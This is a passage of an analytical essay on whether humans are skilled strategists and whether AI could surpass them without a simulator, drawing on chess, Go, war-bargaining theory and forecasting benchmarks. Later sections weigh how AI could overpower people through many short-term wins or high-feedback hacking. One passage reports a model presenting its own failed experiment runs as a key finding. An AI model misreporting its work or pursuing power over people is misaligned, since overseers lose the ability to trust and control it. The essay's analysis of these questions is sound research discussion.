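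To measure the skill of a whole group, we need to compare it with someone outside the group or with a known right answer. Chess offers both. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every position with six or fewer pieces on the board. Anderson and colleagues took about 25 million such positions from amateur games online and 880,000 from games between top players. They counted a move as a blunder if it threw away a win or a draw, then estimated how much more likely players were to choose a given sound move than a given blunder. The ratio would be 1 for someone moving at random. It was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. In a position where half of the legal moves are blunders, a random mover would blunder 50 percent of the time, an amateur about 6 percent and a top player about 1 percent.

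Anderson and colleagues also found that the position usually mattered more than the player. When 90 percent of the possible moves were blunders, players rated 2700 blundered more often than players rated 1200 did when 30 percent were. Anyone who compared only the error rates would conclude that the amateurs were better. Likewise, a capable leader who faces a crisis with almost no good options may have a worse record than a mediocre one who governs in quiet times.

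Equal opponents can also share weaknesses. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a superhuman Go program to judge 5.8 million opening moves that professionals had made since 1950. The quality of the moves hardly improved until 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, and then it rose sharply. It rose even among moves that differed from the program's first choice, so the professionals hadn't just memorized its answers. For 66 years they had been missing better moves that people could learn, and their results against one another didn't show this. Generals and ministers have probably missed more, because they don't have Go's exact rules or definite winner.

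No computer can look up the right move in a war. An army sometimes meets a much less or more skilled opponent, but the two sides usually differ in numbers and weapons too, as Cortés and the Aztecs did, so it is hard to tell how much skill affected the result. The best test would give experienced leaders and novices the same realistic problem many times, with equal forces and against the same opponents. Nobody has run such a test on the decision to start a war.

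Opponents' skill can therefore explain why attackers win only about half of their wars, but not why experts predicted economic growth less accurately than a simple rule did. War also differs from chess in that both sides can lose. The players' scores in a chess game always add up to one point. In contrast, Lebow found that states that started wars reached their political goals in only about a quarter of them, and their opponents did not necessarily gain what they lost. Two very skilled opponents should often have found a way to avoid fighting.

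### The wars that never happen

States settle many disputes without fighting, and this may distort the record. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states that can either agree on how to split $100 or fight for all of it. Fighting costs each state $20, and each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30. If one state instead has a 90 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth $70 to it and −$10 to the other, so the weaker state should give up most of the money without a fight.

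A difference in strength that both sides know about therefore changes the deal but gives neither a reason to fight. Fearon thinks rational leaders fight mainly for two reasons. To get a better deal, they may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, so neither side knows what the other would accept. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal once the balance of power changes.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, concludes that whether a particular crisis ends in war is close to chance, because the bargaining has already taken account of everything both sides know. (Gartzke's proof contained a mistake, and Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, found that correcting it seems to make large samples less useful for testing such theories.)

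If this is roughly right, a list of wars leaves out much of what good strategists achieve. In 1803, for example, the United States doubled its size without a war by buying the Louisiana territory from France. Fearon notes that senators' threats of force apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell.

Fearon doesn't say that the wars that happen are evenly matched, and Gartzke's argument is about which crises lead to war, not about who wins. The missing step comes from a theory about lawsuits by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who argued in 1984 that most disputes that go to trial are close calls. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the reasoning with an example. When the evidence is borderline, the plaintiff may put her chance of winning at 50 percent, while the defendant reads the evidence a little differently and puts it at 16 percent. In a nearly hopeless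 case, a difference in reading of the same size gives estimates of 2.2 and 0.1 percent, so the two sides almost agree and they settle.

By the same logic, weak states would usually give in to much stronger ones, and wars would mostly break out where the result was hard to predict. Attackers might then win about half of their wars even if every leader were highly skilled. Klerman and Lee report strong evidence that trials are not a random sample of disputes, but only modest support for the prediction that plaintiffs win about half of trials. The evidence on war is weaker still. If leaders reliably settled disputes between unequal states, armed disputes should clearly be more common between evenly matched ones, but *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that scholars still don't agree on whether they are.

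The outcomes of disputes may also be easier to predict than the argument implies. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the usual measure of relative power predicts who will prevail in a military dispute barely better than guessing. They used machine learning to combine the same data differently, and the new measure predicted about ten times better. Part of the apparent evenness between opponents therefore came from measuring strength poorly. But most military disputes end without a war, and the ones that become wars may be harder to predict.

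Leaders also make mistakes that have little to do with hidden information. In Fearon's $100 example, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent, for instance if each side puts its chances at 75 percent. Secret weapons or plans could make both estimates reasonable. But Fearon notes that two sides with the same information may also disagree because the problem is too complex for them, which is a limit on their skill. Officials as overconfident as those Friedman studied could easily reach such estimates without any secrets.

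Russia misjudged its chances against Japan in 1904 partly because information was hidden from it and partly through poor judgment. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about its own recently reformed army than any foreigner did, so some of Russia's error was excusable. But Japan also had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and Russia could have made a similar effort. The tsar refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and Russia lost the war.

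States also do badly in crises, many of which end without a war. Since the Second World War, they have failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the international crises they started. Leaders may choose to start only difficult crises, so this isn't a fair sample of their decisions either. Still, hidden information doesn't excuse MacArthur's advance toward the Yalu, because he already held Chinese prisoners.

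### Acting without foresight

People can get what they want in war without predicting much if they respond well to events, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring and correcting the temperature, without a weather forecast. In December 1944, Allied intelligence failed to foresee a major German attack through the Ardennes forest in Belgium. The Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower, rushed in reserves. General George Patton could turn part of his army north within days because his staff had already drawn up plans for an emergency in that area. By late January the Allies had regained nearly all the ground they had lost.

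Leaders can also choose actions that leave them other options. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy began with a naval blockade rather than an air strike, partly because he could still order the strike later. Japan's plan for war in 1904 allowed for the uncertainty in the chief of staff's fifty-fifty forecast. Its leaders knew they might not be able to win a long war, and within weeks of the first attack they sent an envoy to cultivate President Theodore Roosevelt. In 1905, when Japan was short of money and men, it asked Roosevelt to mediate, and it gained control of Korea in the peace talks.

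Correcting failures as they occur can greatly improve a plan's chances. The ten-step plan with an 85 percent chance at each step had a 20 percent chance of success. If the commander can retry each failed step once, with the same chance as before, each step succeeds 1 − 0.15² = 97.8 percent of the time and the whole plan succeeds about 80 percent of the time, even if he can't predict which steps will fail.

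Tetlock's results are weaker evidence about strategic skill than they seem, because a leader may be unable to predict what a rival will do in five years and still prepare sensibly for several possibilities. Gartzke compares a leader to an archer, who doesn't need to understand the physics of an arrow to hit the target. The comparison is limited, though, because an archer learns from hundreds of shots and few leaders start more than one war.

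Second tries also involve losses. The Americans suffered around 80,000 casualties in the Ardennes battle, which a smaller army could not have withstood. When a country can recover from its mistakes because it has more men and fuel than the enemy, it succeeds mostly through strength, which isn't strategic skill by Betts's standard.

A government can quickly call off a blockade, but some decisions, such as an invasion, can't be corrected. Even when correction is possible, somebody has to notice that the plan is failing and be willing to say so. The United States kept escalating in Vietnam for years although its own officials had doubted from the beginning that this would bring victory.

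Poor forecasts don't prove that leaders act badly, but Lebow counted what leaders achieved. Most of the states in his data that started wars missed their political goals, even though they had reserves, allies and opportunities to change course.

### What staffs and theories add

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply to intuition, and a state doesn't have to rely on one person's intuition. It can collect information through its embassies and spies, have staff officers calculate supplies, consult historians and let ministers argue.

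Such methods are much more reliable for planning supply than for predicting who will win. According to a summary by the Dupuy Institute, an American group that studies data on past combat, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the main ways to assess military strength are all plausible but unproven. These include the old rule that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender, and the Lanchester equations, which calculate each side's losses from numbers and firepower. Predictions from theories about how armies use their forces have also done poorly. No theory of victory has passed nearly as many tests as the theories engineers rely on.

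A whole group of experts can also hold on to a bad theory. For centuries, Go players wrote books of recommended openings, argued about them and tested them in real games, but they still needed a much stronger player to show them how much they had missed. Military doctrine has been tested far less often than Go openings.

Extra time for thought doesn't make up for missing knowledge. Anderson and colleagues found that in online games where each player had three minutes, extra seconds reduced the blunder rate of strong players proportionally more than that of weak ones. Time also helped less in positions with many possible blunders. Deliberation probably also helps most in war planning when people already know what to look for, although planning a war over several months is very different from choosing a move in ten seconds.

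Organizations do seem to improve decisions when their members can check one another. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost argues that leaders get better information when government agencies compete to provide it. Using data on countries around the world from 1946 to 2015, Jost finds that how well states do in crises depends on how they organize their advisers. *Informing the Leader*, which examines records of American deliberations during the Cold War, proposes that an adviser's position matters because of the information it gives him. It challenges the familiar idea that diplomats always favor talks and soldiers always favor force. A president who stops consulting diplomats may therefore miss facts that no other adviser has.

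Jost argues that some leaders don't build good institutions because agencies strong enough to correct a leader are also strong enough to punish one. Leaders who fear for their position therefore often prefer to know less. In ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, an interview with Jost, the examples include Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping before China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam, and Lyndon Johnson, who all gradually cut themselves off from their own sources of information.

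States can therefore make up for some of the missing feedback, as the Canadian intelligence analysts' good forecasts also suggest. But analysis works best on supply and on questions about the next few months. It is weakest on an enemy's resolve and on what will follow a victory, the two questions that matter most when a leader decides whether to fight. Better procedures can also be of little use if the leader doesn't want to hear what the analysts conclude.

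### Poor compared with what?

Whether we call a grandmaster good at chess depends on whom we compare him with. In a simple endgame, he is roughly a hundred times as likely to play a given sound move as a given blunder, but he would still lose almost every game to the best computer programs. People who say that humans are bad at strategy often compare real leaders with an imaginary one who makes no mistakes, and we don't know how much better that leader would do.

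Luck limits how much skill can improve a record. Jerdee and Newman model contests by assuming that a coin toss decides a share α of the games and skill decides the rest. Even an infinitely good player would win only 1 − α/2 of the time. If luck decided half of all wars, a perfect strategist with average forces would win 75 percent of them, compared with 50 percent for an average strategist. If luck decided a tenth, the perfect strategist would win 95 percent. Jerdee and Newman found little sign of this kind of luck in most sports and games, but nobody has measured it for war.

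An ideal standard can mislead even in chess. *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out that chess engines evaluate a move as though another engine would reply. Against a person, a slightly worse move that sets a difficult problem may work better. Likewise, a bluff that would fail against a perfectly informed enemy may be a good choice against a real one, so a leader who departs from the textbook hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

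Compared with other animals, humans are excellent strategists. Chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory and attack neighbors they outnumber, which takes some judgment, but they don't negotiate alliances with a third group or store food for a future campaign. The comparison shows that human groups can plan and coordinate far better than any other species, but much of this advantage comes from language and inherited knowledge, so it doesn't show that any one person is a brilliant strategist.

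It is less clear that experienced leaders are better than novices. Tetlock's experts easily beat undergraduates, but Green and Armstrong's experts on conflict hardly did better than students. The evidence that training helps is much stronger at the tactical level.

### The claim that survives

The evidence doesn't show that humans lack strategic skill. Attackers' near-even record in war could come from evenly matched opponents, from the way disputes turn into wars, or from luck. People who make bad long-range forecasts may still be able to prepare for several possible futures or correct a failing plan.

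The evidence does support a narrower claim, that experts and leaders often make avoidable mistakes when they judge whether a war is worth starting, how an opponent will respond or what will follow a victory. They could have avoided these mistakes with information and methods already available to them. Experts did worse than simple rules on the same questions, a two-minute lesson made officials' judgments more accurate, and several leaders shut out the agencies that could have corrected them. Strong opponents and hard cases don't explain these mistakes. Long experience also seems to do little to prevent them, though nobody knows how many more wars a leader who avoided them would win.

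## What does this imply for the simulator objection?

The evidence weakens the rejoinder considerably. Its sixth premise is that people can't learn strategic skill from war and politics, but people do learn tactics from staged battles, and they learn short-range forecasting from scored questions. The premise holds best for the decision to start a war. The seventh premise, that experts and leaders have a poor record, is true of the officials Friedman studied and of many states that started wars, but not of the Canadian intelligence analysts. The eighth premise, that a poor record shows a lack of skill, is the weakest.

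The reply from human success is also open to doubt, because it depends on premise 5, that humans came to dominate in large part through strategic skill. The rejoinder can't refute that premise, but anyone who relies on it has to give evidence for it, and a mixed record is weak evidence.

### What else could explain human dominance?

Technology, numbers and accumulated knowledge could explain most of it. Barak and Edelman remark that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he could build on more earlier work, not because he was smarter. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Modern humans differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors couldn't do.

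The conquest of the Aztecs also looks less like a triumph of cunning when we count the other Spanish advantages. Tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought alongside Cortés, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population before the final siege. Still, winning and keeping those allies took some strategy.

Groups can also learn strategy that none of their members worked out. If armies copy the methods of past winners, good methods spread even when nobody knows why they work. This is learning without a simulator, so it gives the reply some support. But this learning took thousands of years and many lost wars, and a machine gets much of the result just by reading military history.

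### Why the skeptics still haven't won

Even if humans are bad at strategy, the skeptics still need separate support for their third premise, that a high level of strategic skill requires a simulator. People are also bad at mental arithmetic, yet Barak and Edelman note that a $10 calculator can now do sums that no one on earth can.

A weak human record could mean that humans are easy opponents, which would give a machine room to do better, or that nobody can excel at strategy, machines included. Go professionals missed better moves for 66 years, so a program that found them had a large advantage. People also do badly at roulette, but a machine would do no better on a fair wheel. Tetlock's statistical models beat his experts by a wide margin, which suggests that people leave some room for improvement, but only on questions with long series of past data. Nobody has found a method that clearly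 beats people at judging an enemy's resolve or the aftermath of a victory, so either explanation could be right for those questions.

The third premise also has a newer counterexample. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on short-range questions, and they reached that level without a simulator of world politics. This shows that a machine can learn one part of strategy from records, although forecasting well doesn't make it a good strategist.

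Self-driving cars suggest a weaker version of the premise, in which learning without a simulator is possible but very slow. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the cars' development to AlphaZero's self-play, because better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. This cycle took hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for the cars, because a company can't let its cars crash a million times to learn from the results.

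### Low validity and scarce practice

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions affect machines differently. Low validity limits any learner that uses the same cues. In the earlier lens model example with an unpredictable environment, the judge's accuracy was 0.19 and the best linear formula's was 0.30. A machine could close that gap by weighting the cues correctly every time. To do better than 0.30, it would have to find new cues or combine the existing ones in ways that a linear formula can't. This is sometimes possible. For example, Carroll and Kenkel's machine learning methods got far more out of the usual data on military power than the standard measure did.

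Scarce practice limits a human career, but a machine can learn from other people's careers. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens a year, where a token is a word or part of one, and that future AI systems will train on about a trillion. That is 500,000 years of such experience. (They write five million, apparently by a slip in the arithmetic.)

Even so, the record of wars is short. After n cases, a cue for a yes-or-no outcome clearly stands out from chance only if it is right about this often:

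0.5 + 1/√n

Arsht's collection of 3,580 battles could reveal a cue that is right 52 percent of the time. But Lindley and Schildkraut's list of 79 wars could only reveal a cue that is right at least 61 percent of the time. If a machine tested 100 useless cues on either list, about two would pass by luck. Many of the cases are also out of date, because a pattern from wars fought with muskets may not hold in wars fought with drones.

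A machine can also learn from crises, trade disputes, lawsuits and the memoirs of everyone involved, which gives it much more material, but nobody knows how much it can learn about an invasion from a trade dispute. So a machine may escape the shortage of practice that limits people on battles and short-range political events, but it escapes only partly on the decision to start a war, because humanity as a whole has had little practice at that.

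Records can also reveal the answer indirectly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. According to the Carnegie Endowment's notes on an interview with Kapoor, he and Narayanan also found major methodological flaws in models that predicted civil wars. Historians write about a war after they know who won it, so a model trained on their books could easily make the same kind of mistake. For similar reasons, *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims that AI matches top forecasters when those claims rest on questions whose answers people already knew.

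### Does intelligence help less at long range?

In 2022, Barak and Edelman made the most developed case against superhuman strategists. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubted it would gain a large advantage in long-term strategy.

They separate work that people can judge on its own merits from work that they can judge only by carrying it out. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but no one can test a ten-year plan for a company or a country that way. They also think the usual comparison between humans and AI is the wrong one, because people will have AI tools of their own. They suggest comparing a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers to a firm run entirely by AI.

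Their main claim is that extra intelligence helps less as the horizon gets longer. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple rules a few days ahead, but the advantage shrinks with time, until the best anyone can do is give the average for the season. They expect the same of economies and wars, where many people react to one another and small events can have large effects. An elaborate plan with a branch for every countermove is then of little use, because events soon take a course that none of the branches covers.

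As evidence they cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests of cognitive ability:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

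They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers. But the average member of parliament scored higher than about three quarters of men, and the average doctor higher than almost nine tenths. Yet the heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors.

The scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The test's scale stops at 9, which is two standard deviations above the mean, so no group could have averaged three standard deviations above it. Medical schools select students by grades, while voters and boards look for other things, such as charm or loyalty. Among chief executives, the average score rises with the size of the company, though we would expect it to fall if intelligence mattered less for bigger decisions. The table also doesn't measure how well people did their jobs, since it only describes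 who got them.

Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay executives so much that they would hire smarter ones if it helped. But a board can learn whether it helps only if it can tell which executives were good, and Barak and Edelman admit that people often can't, even in hindsight. So choosing leaders may itself be a task with poor feedback.

Their other argument concerns training. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaZero, a system may get its reward only at the end of a long series of actions. If each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 35 percent of attempts avoid one for ten steps but only 0.5 percent do for fifty, so the system has hardly any successes to learn from. In chess it can go back to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can replay a real war from an earlier point, such as June 1941, when Hitler invaded the Soviet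 Union.

This is a serious obstacle, but length alone doesn't seem to cause it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research mathematics, after helping to solve long-open problems. A mathematical proof can have thousands of steps, but a mathematician or a program can check each one. A step in a war plan can look correct for months before it turns out to have been a disaster.

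One reader of the essay commented that an AI needs only a single plan that outwits people, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. That is a fair criticism of the title's claim that AI "won't take it over", but not of their argument, which is about how large an advantage AI is likely to have. Another reader said that scientists also pursue long-term programs, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter. If so, the table of scores doesn't separate long-term from short-term work very well.

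### A test of the horizon claim

The Forecasting Research Institute has used Freeciv, a computer game about civilizations, to test something close to the main claim. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, gave language models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about its later course. On yes-or-no questions, nine models had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. At the longest range, the models did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

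In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) then compared stronger models with weaker ones. They asked the models for a range of likely values, such as the size of a civilization's treasury, instead of a yes-or-no answer. At 30 turns, the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was 0.67. At 210 turns it was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to be less accurate.

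The problem arose where something grew faster and faster and then stopped. More capable models were better at detecting the growth, but projected it too far. On simulated epidemics that a public-health measure eventually halted, the correlation was −0.62, but on series that grew in a straight line before falling it was +0.61. Long-range forecasts of real measles outbreaks gave a similar result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, given figures from Brazil's inflation in the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might end it but still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

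These results go beyond diminishing returns, but they don't fully support Barak and Edelman. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models still did better at the longest range (a correlation of 0.45). The tested models are also no longer the strongest. They scored between 114 and 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The pattern is still worrying for strategy, because a leader whose army has advanced quickly for three weeks needs to know when the advance will stop, and the more capable models missed this kind of turn.

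### Are people already near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor think many real-world tasks, including forecasting, have high "irreducible error" (error that no forecaster can avoid because the events are partly random), and that people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.

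The forecasting prediction has held so far, since the best AI systems are only about level with superforecasters and Metaculus's professionals. But AI systems were well behind a year earlier, so the prediction has only just begun to be seriously tested. The contests also aren't purely political, and Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say how large a margin would count as meaningful.

If people are near the limit, the bots should now stop improving. Wilson finds that the bots' gain on the professionals between spring and summer of 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784). This is consistent with a ceiling, but also with steady progress over a short period. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats the prediction as a good test case and expects a clear answer within about two years.

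We can't settle this from the scores alone. Even a forecaster who knew the true probability of every event would have a Brier score above zero. If every question had an outcome with a true probability of 89 percent, that forecaster's expected score would be 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.098. The superforecasters' ForecastBench index corresponds to a Brier score of 0.097, so they could be almost perfect or have a lot of room to improve, depending on how uncertain the questions were.

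There is some reason to doubt that people have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. An hour of training made volunteers more accurate, and pooling their forecasts helped further. Neither earlier level was the limit, and nobody has shown that further improvement is impossible.

### What the records leave out

Even a superhuman forecaster might be a mediocre strategist, because a strategist has to know what would happen under each possible plan, and we only see the result of the one that was carried out. For example, nobody observed what Russia would have done if NATO had sent troops to Ukraine in January 2022.

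Leaders who send troops to a border mainly when they already expect an attack leave a misleading record, as 200 imaginary crises show:

| Crises | Attacks when troops went | Attacks when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous ones | 32 of 80 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 100 calmer ones | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All 200 | 33 of 100 (33%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Sending troops made an attack less likely in both kinds of crisis, but attacks were more common overall after deployments. A machine whose only input was whether troops were sent would therefore forecast a 33 percent chance of attack with a deployment and 20 percent without one. These forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but a leader who took them as advice would keep the troops at home.

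A machine that also accounted for how dangerous each crisis was could avoid the mistake. Alexander describes doing this by forecasting every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. But leaders often act on things that never enter the records, such as a spy's warning or a bad feeling about an ambassador's tone.

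FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* tries to solve this for decisions that haven't happened yet. The company, which sells AI forecasts, limits its method to cases where one person decides, the forecaster has full context, the decision will come soon, and the choice is hard to reverse. If the forecaster knows everything the decider knows, then learning which option she chose reveals nothing else about the world, and any difference between the two forecasts must come from the choice itself. A foundation considering a grant may meet these conditions, but a president who shares the decision with a cabinet and a legislature usually doesn't. Although the method addresses the right question, it doesn't supply the missing evidence, because the AI still learned about deployments from a history in which each crisis happened once.

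In Freeciv, researchers can supply that evidence. Lee and colleagues copied saved games, turned a civilization into a republic or gave it 500 gold, and played on to see what changed. They also propose to replay the same position many times, which would show whether an event had a 60 or a 90 percent chance. Nobody can find that out about the fall of Kyiv. But they describe these trials as demonstrations, and they warn that skill at forecasting the game's civilizations, which follow fixed rules, may not carry over to human opponents who adapt.

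Human opponents do adapt, which is another reason forecasting success transfers only in part. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* points out that an umbrella doesn't keep the rain from falling, but governments respond to one another's moves. A forecaster on Metaculus is like the person with the umbrella, because his prediction doesn't affect how Ethiopians vote, whereas a general's attack changes what the enemy does next.

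Adaptation also turns one of the machine's advantages into a weakness. A formula beats a clinician partly because it always weighs the same cues in the same way. Patients don't study the formula in order to deceive it, but an enemy would. A machine that had learned from Egypt's harmless exercises before October 1973 could have been fooled more reliably than Israeli intelligence was.

Even practice in a perfect simulator doesn't remove this danger. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, beat a superhuman program in 14 of 15 games. He used a tactic that another program had found by searching for the first one's weaknesses. The superhuman program had played millions of games against itself, but never against an opponent who played that way.

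### Work that nobody can score automatically

Forecasts can also be scored once the outcome is known, but much of a strategist's work, such as deciding which problem matters or noticing that a plan rests on a bad assumption, can't be scored this way. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on office work that is a little like this. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models also tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better human work.

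*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test of slightly older models from the month before, and shows in more detail what went wrong. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at open-ended ones that took judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Hogarth's physician made the same kind of mistake when he took the typhoid he had spread as proof of his insight.

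Models show a similar gap in research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15 percent of the paper's gains, even though the tasks gave quick results and the models could run as many experiments as their budget allowed. By contrast, Mantell and Stewart report that general-purpose models took six months to go from struggling at Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

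This is the best current evidence for the skeptics, since it suggests that AI is still much stronger on tasks where results are scored. But it isn't evidence of a permanent limit. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably on most first tries. Designing a chart or a small experiment is also very different from planning a war, which nobody has tested the models on.

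### Could AI win without long-range strategy?

Barak and Edelman assume that a machine would need a large advantage in long-term planning to overpower people. But many short-term advantages might be enough. Suppose a conflict consists of 101 small, independent contests, and the side that wins most of them wins the conflict. A side with a 55 percent chance in each contest wins the conflict about 84 percent of the time, without having to plan beyond the next contest. It can also revise its plan after each one, which makes a long plan considerably more likely to succeed.

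*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. That is nearly 16 doublings, and it required no knowledge of the distant future. The AI didn't have to be much better than a good human at any single forecast, because it could research and bet on hundreds of markets a week. Speed evidently mattered here, though Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters little in most areas.

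The founder doubted that he could do it again. His AI had taken most of the easy money, and others had built similar systems to compete for the rest. Short-term advantages in politics may run out in the same way. They also add up only if each success leads somewhere useful and no single loss is fatal. Japan won a series of battles in early 1942, but the victories took it further into a war it couldn't win.

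A more troubling reply is that AI might gain power through work with high validity. Hacking is the clearest example. An attacker can copy a piece of software, attack it thousands of times, restart it after each failure, and see each time whether the attack worked. The copy is a perfect simulator, so the skeptics' objection doesn't apply. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of this kind of skill. Much of engineering also gives quick and definite feedback, though new machines still need real-world trials.

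This reply is stronger if humans are poor strategists. If people came to dominate mainly through better tools and knowledge, a machine could do the same without ever becoming a great strategist. In that case, the skeptics would be right about strategy, but that shouldn't reassure them.

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will excel at hacking and engineering, but they answer that people will have the same tools and could use them to write software they can prove secure. Whether this works depends on whether defenders get the tools in time and install the repairs, and on whether the strongest systems remain on their side. That question has very little to do with whether anyone can learn strategy without a simulator.
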